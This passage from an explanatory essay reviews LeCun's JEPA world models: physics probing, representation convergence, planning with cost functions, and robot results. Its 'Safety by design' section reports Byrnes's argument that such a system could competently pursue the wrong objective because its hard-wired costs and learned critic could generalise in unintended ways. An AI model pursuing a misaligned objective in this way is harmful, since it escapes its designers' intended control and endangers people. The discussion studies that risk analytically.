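In the NYU deck, LeCun also calls for work on the geometry of energy surfaces, on scaling laws and bounds, and on ways to regularize latent variables. The last problem matters most for video. The latent variable z is meant to carry information that the past doesn't contain, such as which way the pen falls. If z can carry unlimited information, the predictor can read the whole answer from it, every future gets low energy, and the model collapses again. In the Harvard deck, LeCun suggests adding noise to z and penalising the number of bits it carries about y. LeJEPA's theorems don't address this problem because LeJEPA has no latent variable. In its basic form, it has no separate predictor either. The new guarantees therefore concern only the encoder. Representing several possible futures was the original reason for preferring JEPA, but there is no comparable theory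 for the part that should do this.

Progress on scaling is empirical. Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, fitted a formula that predicted the results of 85 new training runs about as accurately as repeating a run with another random seed. It overestimated the results of runs four times longer than any it was fitted to. The theorems of Klindt and colleagues describe the best possible solution given unlimited data, but they do not show that training finds it or how many examples that takes. The shape of the energy surface away from the data is still largely unexplored.

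### Do generative models learn physics?

Psychologists test what infants know about physics by showing them impossible events, such as an object that vanishes behind a screen, and measuring their surprise. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025), by Quentin Garrido, LeCun and colleagues, applied this test to video models, using prediction error as the measure of surprise. According to *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (2026), models that predict in representation space, like V-JEPA, had higher prediction error on impossible events in these tests, while models that predict pixels performed closer to chance. This was the best direct evidence for LeCun's claim.

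Later work has weakened it. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) studied three open video diffusion models. They ran each model in reverse to turn real videos into noise, recorded its internal activity, and trained a linear classifier on that activity to tell possible events from impossible ones. Averaged over two benchmarks, the classifier was right 81% of the time for the best diffusion model and 71% for a version of V-JEPA 2. It did no better than guessing on the compressed video that the diffusion models take as input, so the information must arise inside the models. In a separate test, Esmati and colleagues also recovered a ball's starting position and speed.

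Garrido and colleagues measured the model's prediction error, whereas Esmati and colleagues trained a classifier on labelled examples. Such a classifier can find information that the model never uses. The scores also depend on the type of classifier. In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026), V-JEPA models scored 43–48% on one benchmark with a linear classifier and over 93% with one that could compare moments in time. The generative models showed the same pattern.

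The output of generative models is less impressive than what researchers find inside them. OpenAI's Sora, Google DeepMind's Veo and NVIDIA's Cosmos continue real scenes with striking coherence, but Esmati and colleagues cite tests in which larger video diffusion models still failed to extrapolate simple mechanics. The models imitated the nearest familiar example when a case fell outside the range of their training data. *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026) also reports "pronounced deficits" on recent benchmarks, even though its probes recovered gravity precisely from the activations of three models.

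LeCun's "NO!!!" to training generative models on continuous data is therefore wrong as stated. Such models can be trained, and they learn information about physics. The NYU deck includes a video generated by a navigation model that LeCun co-developed. The narrower claim that generative models do not yet apply this information reliably and may waste capacity on detail can still be defended.

### A small text model against large ones

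On 29 October 2026, Balestriero and LeCun released a paper on the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the conjecture that large models trained on different kinds of data converge on the same representation of the world. *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d’un LLM* (Cadot, 2026) presented the paper as possible proof that size does not make a language model good.

Balestriero and LeCun trained a JEPA with 109 million parameters on the texts that accompany 940 million web images, without the images. They trained it to give similar representations to different descriptions of the same image. Then they took 1,024 images with captions and compared each caption's ten nearest neighbours in the JEPA with its image's ten nearest neighbours in DINOv2, an image model. The average overlap was 0.184, against 0.154 for Qwen2.5-72B, a language model about 660 times larger, and about 0.01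 for chance. A next-token model the same size as the JEPA, trained on the same texts, reached 0.111.

Much of the advantage comes from training on pairs of captions that describe the same image. A JEPA trained without such pairs, by matching two masked copies of one text, scored only 0.088, below next-token prediction. The training method also matters, since in a smaller test next-token prediction barely improved when it was trained on caption pairs too.

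The Korean forum summary *플라토닉 표현 정리* (2026) stresses that most of the texts also came from an automatic captioner with access to the images. When Balestriero and LeCun replaced its captions with paraphrases made from text alone, the score in one comparison fell from 0.107 to 0.060. They acknowledge that the lead over large language models relies on these captions. Mineault (2026) notes in *Platonic Representations in visual cortex* that the hypothesis behind the measure is disputed.

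Agreement with an image model does not test reasoning or the ability to predict what happens next, and the small JEPA cannot hold a conversation. If anything, the result fits poorly with LeCun's view that text provides too little information, because a network that received only text came to group scenes much as image models do. That text did, however, include captions written by a model that could process images.

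## Reasoning and planning with a world model

In his fourth prediction, LeCun pairs JEPA with inference by optimization. Like chain of thought, this lets a system use more computation on harder problems, but the system searches among predicted states of the world instead of writing text.

### How the search works

The system encodes the present observation x as a representation s₀. It then takes a candidate sequence of H actions, and the world model predicts the state after each one:

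s₀ = Enc(x), sₜ₊₁ = Pred(sₜ, aₜ)

A task cost C measures how far the final state is from the goal, and a guardrail cost G penalises dangerous states anywhere along the way. The system adjusts the actions to make the total as small as possible:

minimise C(s_H) + λ [G(s₁) + … + G(s_H)] over a₀, …, a_{H−1}

The designer chooses the weight λ. Suppose a robot stands at (0, 0) on a grid, its goal is (3, 0), and it can make three moves of one square. A child is sitting at (2, 0). The task cost is the squared distance from the goal, and G is 1 on the child's square and 0 elsewhere. With λ = 5, the costs are:

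| Plan | Squares visited | Task cost | Guardrail cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | (1, 0), (2, 0), (3, 0) | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Detour | (0, 1), (1, 1), (2, 1) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Stay put | (0, 0) | 9 | 0 | 9 |

The guardrail makes the robot take a detour that ends short of the goal instead of going straight through the child's square. With λ = 1, however, the straight path would have a cost of only 1 and the robot would choose it, so this kind of guardrail works only if its weight is large enough.

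In the NYU deck, LeCun calls the scheme "identical to Model Predictive Control", except that the world model is trained. Engineers have used model predictive control in industrial plants since the 1970s, usually with equations they wrote or fitted for the plant. The controller carries out only the first action or first few actions of a plan, observes the result and plans again. The robot in the example reaches its goal after the detour by replanning in this way.

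The search is often simple. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) uses the cross-entropy method. The program draws 300 random action sequences, keeps the 30 with the best predicted outcomes, and draws 300 new ones from a bell curve fitted to those 30, continuing for up to 30 rounds. One plan can require simulating 9,000 sequences, and the method doesn't guarantee finding the best one.

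### From simulated blocks to a robot arm

Two months before the lecture, Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *DINO-WM*, trained a world model on recorded movements in six simulated environments, with the image model DINOv2 as a fixed encoder. A picture of the desired end state defined each task. In Push-T, a round pusher has to move a T-shaped block into a position reachable within 25 steps. Planning with DINO-WM succeeded in 90% of 50 trials, compared with 30% for DreamerV3, a world model trained to reconstruct images. DreamerV3 normally learns from rewards, though, and received none here. It did slightly better than DINO-WM in simple mazes. After training on four block shapes, DINO-WM succeeded in only 34% of trials with other shapes.

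*Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* (2025) introduced a planner called PLDM, which also learns from recorded actions without rewards. Its experiments covered only deterministic worlds. In a later test on unfamiliar mazes, PLDM reached every goal 5 to 8 squares away but only 44% of those 13 to 16 squares away. The best reinforcement-learning baseline reached 88% and 48%, so planning lost its advantage on the longer routes.

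*V-JEPA 2* (2025) extended the approach to real robots. After training on ordinary video, the model learned the effects of actions from less than 62 hours of robot recordings. It then controlled arms in two laboratories that were not in those recordings. It picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of trials, and did the same with a box in 65%. Octo, a model trained to imitate recorded robot movements, succeeded in 15% of trials with the cup and 10% with the box. A planner based on NVIDIA's video generator Cosmos was tried in one of the laboratories and never succeeded at either task. It needed four minutes to choose each action, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2.

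These figures come from ten trials with each object in each laboratory. Besides the final goal, the robot received two pictures as help, one of the object in its grip and one of the object near its destination. The experimenters also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked.

LeWorldModel is much smaller, with 15 million parameters, and trains on a single graphics processor in a few hours. It plans in under a second, up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM. It did better than DINO-WM on Push-T but slightly worse at moving a cube in a simulated 3D scene. In the simplest test, moving between two rooms, it did worse than both DINO-WM and PLDM. The goals were 25 timesteps away in most of these tests, and Maes and colleagues write that planning "remains restricted to short horizons".

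### Hierarchical planning

LeCun illustrates the difficulty of planning far ahead with a trip from his office at NYU to Paris. Nobody can plan it as a sequence of muscle movements. Even with two options per step, there are about 10³⁰ possible sequences of 100 steps. A person first decides to fly, which makes getting to the airport a subgoal, then decides how to get there, which makes getting to the street a subgoal, and so on down to standing up from the chair. In LeCun's design, a world model at each level predicts further ahead and in less detail than the one below it, and its predictions become goals for the lower level.

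In January 2025 this was mostly a diagram. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) tested a two-level version, using V-JEPA 2's robot model, DINO-WM and PLDM as the lower level. This time the robot arm received only one goal image.

| Task | One level | Two levels |
|---|---|---|
| Robot arm, move a cup | 0% | 70% |
| Robot arm, move a box | 0% | 60% |
| Robot arm, open or close a drawer | 30% | 70% |
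| Push-T, goal 25 steps away | 84% | 89% |
| Push-T, goal 75 steps away | 17% | 61% |
| Maze, goal 13–16 squares away | 44% | 83% |

The single-level planner scored zero with the cup because the arm must first move away from the goal to fetch it, which raises the predicted cost. The second level supplies the subgoals, which people provided in the V-JEPA 2 experiments. These are the strongest results for LeCun's programme on a physical robot, but they cover only a few seconds of tabletop work.

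In that experiment, both levels shared one representation. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) gave each level its own, which is closer to LeCun's proposal. A simulated four-legged robot reached its goal in a maze 18% of the time with one level, 39% with two, 73% with three and 63% with four. On Push-T the three-level model did poorly, probably because the recordings were too short to provide enough training data. Zhang and colleagues also applied the method to recordings of real robots, but they compared the planned paths with those of human operators instead of running the plans on a robot.

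### Wrong models, uncertain outcomes and mixed choices

A planner selects the action sequence with the lowest predicted cost, but the prediction may be low because the model is wrong. The more sequences the planner tries, the more likely it is to find one whose cost the model underestimates. *JEPA-TTT* (2026) shows a case in which the environment's dynamics changed and the unchanged model gave a higher score to the plan that did worse in practice.

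One remedy is to keep training the model while it is in use. *AdaJEPA* (Wang, Bounou and colleagues, 2026) compares each predicted state with what actually happens and makes one small correction to the model before planning again. In unfamiliar mazes this raised success from 53% to 79%, and in a separate test on Push-T it added at most 0.03 seconds per plan. It helped little when the experimenters changed the colours that distinguish the block from its target. All the tests were simulations, where a bad first action does no damage. A real robot could be damaged by a mistake before it learns from it, so LeCun's problem of "preventing bad plans in uncertain parts of the space" remains open.

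Even with a perfect model, several outcomes may be possible, and LeCun's latent variable is meant to represent them. He proposes planning for either the average or the worst case, which can lead to different choices. For example, a shortcut that usually saves ten minutes but sometimes ends in a collision may be better than a longer route on average but worse in the worst case. Most JEPA planners still predict a single future. *VJEPA* (2026), which despite its name is not one of Meta's V-JEPA models, predicts a probability distribution over future states. *EpicWorldModel* (2026) uses flow matching, a close relative of diffusion, to generate representations of different possible futures. It reports high success rates when the planner can observe only part of its surroundings. LeCun's advice to abandon probabilistic and generative models therefore looks too broad, since their methods are helping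 to fill a gap in his own design.

There has been less progress on mixed search, which covers both discrete choices and continuous movements. The trip to Paris involves both. Gradient descent can adjust a steering angle in small steps, but there are no intermediate options between a taxi and a train. Research has mostly reduced the computation needed for continuous search. *WARP-JEPA* (2026), for example, trains a network to propose plans, which a fixed H-JEPA world model then scores. Its test tasks, like those of LeWorldModel and H-JEPA, involve continuous movements and no explicit choice like the one between a taxi and a train.

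### Safety by design

LeCun argues that his architecture would be safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". Developers train a language model to refuse dangerous requests, but an unusual prompt may still get past that training. LeCun's system would score every plan with a cost function whose guardrail terms are "immutable". This is an advantage because engineers can read an explicit cost function and users cannot change it through prompts.

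But the guarantee covers only the predicted cost. If the world model wrongly predicts that the child will move aside, the plan with the lowest cost may lead to a collision. The representation also has to include the hazard. In one of Zhang and colleagues' simulations, an agent shared four rooms with an object that moved independently. The higher levels of the model kept track of the agent but gradually lost the object's position, because they could not predict it far ahead. JEPA is designed to discard unpredictable detail, which may include the movements of a child. Guardrails would therefore have to work at the lowest level too, as they do in LeCun's diagram.

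AdaJEPA changes part of the encoder during use, so the same scene can get a different representation and therefore a different guardrail cost, even though the cost formula is fixed. JEPA-TTT avoids this by freezing both the encoder and the part that scores the plans.

The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes raised a more basic objection to LeCun's 2022 paper in a 2023 essay. The paper divides the cost into a hard-wired part and a trainable "critic" that learns to anticipate it. Byrnes argued that a machine built this way could pursue the wrong objective very competently, because nobody knows how to write hard-wired costs that would make it care about people, and because the critic could generalise in ways its designers did not intend.

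LeCun has long answered objections of this kind by arguing that people would have to be foolish to build a powerful machine without safeguards in its objective, and that engineers will refine those safeguards step by step, as they did with jet engines. This is plausible for failures that engineers can observe and correct in time, but it describes safety through testing and revision more than safety by design. LeCun in effect concedes part of Byrnes's point by listing "Learning Cost Modules" in his slides among the problems to solve. If the system must learn its costs from examples of human behaviour, they can be wrong in much the same way as a fine-tuned language model.

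There is also little experimental evidence on guardrails. DINO-WM, V-JEPA 2, LeWorldModel and H-JEPA minimise only the distance to a goal or subgoal. *LeWAM* (2026), which describes another JEPA for controlling robots, states that physical deployment "requires independent safety mechanisms".

### Cats, dinner tables and driving lessons

In April 2026, LeCun was still asking for a domestic robot and a "Level-5" car, which can drive itself anywhere a person could. Robots do not yet match the ten-year-old at the dinner table or the cat in his examples, but the closest attempts mostly use methods he advises against. Vision-language-action models, for example, start from a model trained on images and text and learn to output movements by imitating human operators. The company Physical Intelligence reported in 2025 that one such model, π0.5, could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not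 in its training data, though not reliably.

A version of π0.5 was also among the baselines for the hierarchical planner. It moved the cup in 68% of trials and the box in 36%, while the planner managed 70% and 60% with about 1/77 as much training data. The difference for the cup is negligible, and the π0.5 model received its instructions in words instead of a goal image. LeCun's approach was competitive on this narrow task and needed far less data, but it has not produced a robot that can tidy a kitchen.

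Self-driving cars have come closer to his standard. By mid-2025 Waymo's cars had driven 100 million miles without a human driver, within mapped areas of several American cities. They combine cameras, radar and laser sensors with learned models of how other road users will behave. In February 2026 Waymo presented a simulator based on Genie 3, a generative world model from Google DeepMind. In his Brown slides, LeCun lists "world simulators" and "generative models" among the things world models should not be. Research models such as *AD-E2E-JEPA* (2026) apply JEPA to driving.

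Waymo's cars meet the driving test in ability, at least where they operate, but not in speed of learning. A learner who practices for 20 hours at 30 miles an hour drives only 600 miles, but a 17-year-old also starts with 17 years of experience of the physical world. A fair comparison with V-JEPA 2 should therefore include the million hours of video that LeCun reports for the model's first stage of training, about ten times as long as a 17-year-old has been awake. Its 62 hours of robot recordings are close to the learner's 20 hours of practice, but it gained much less skill from them.

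### AMI Labs

LeCun's company, AMI Labs, has its headquarters in Paris and is led by Alexandre LeBrun, who previously headed the medical AI company Nabla. In March 2026 it announced raising about $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the investment. In the Brown slides, LeCun says the company aims to become "the main provider of intelligent systems" in the long run, and he names industries ranging from healthcare to defence. One of his examples is a jet engine with more than 1,000 sensors. A hierarchical JEPA could learn from the sensor data to predict the effects of an intervention.

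Researchers at AMI Labs publish with universities. AdaJEPA and H-JEPA both have authors from the company and describe their methods in detail, but the experiments are small, and neither paper describes a commercial product or a robot controlled by the model. The best results on real robot arms, from V-JEPA 2 and the two-level planner, came from work at Meta. Zhang and colleagues name a test on a physical robot as a next step for H-JEPA.
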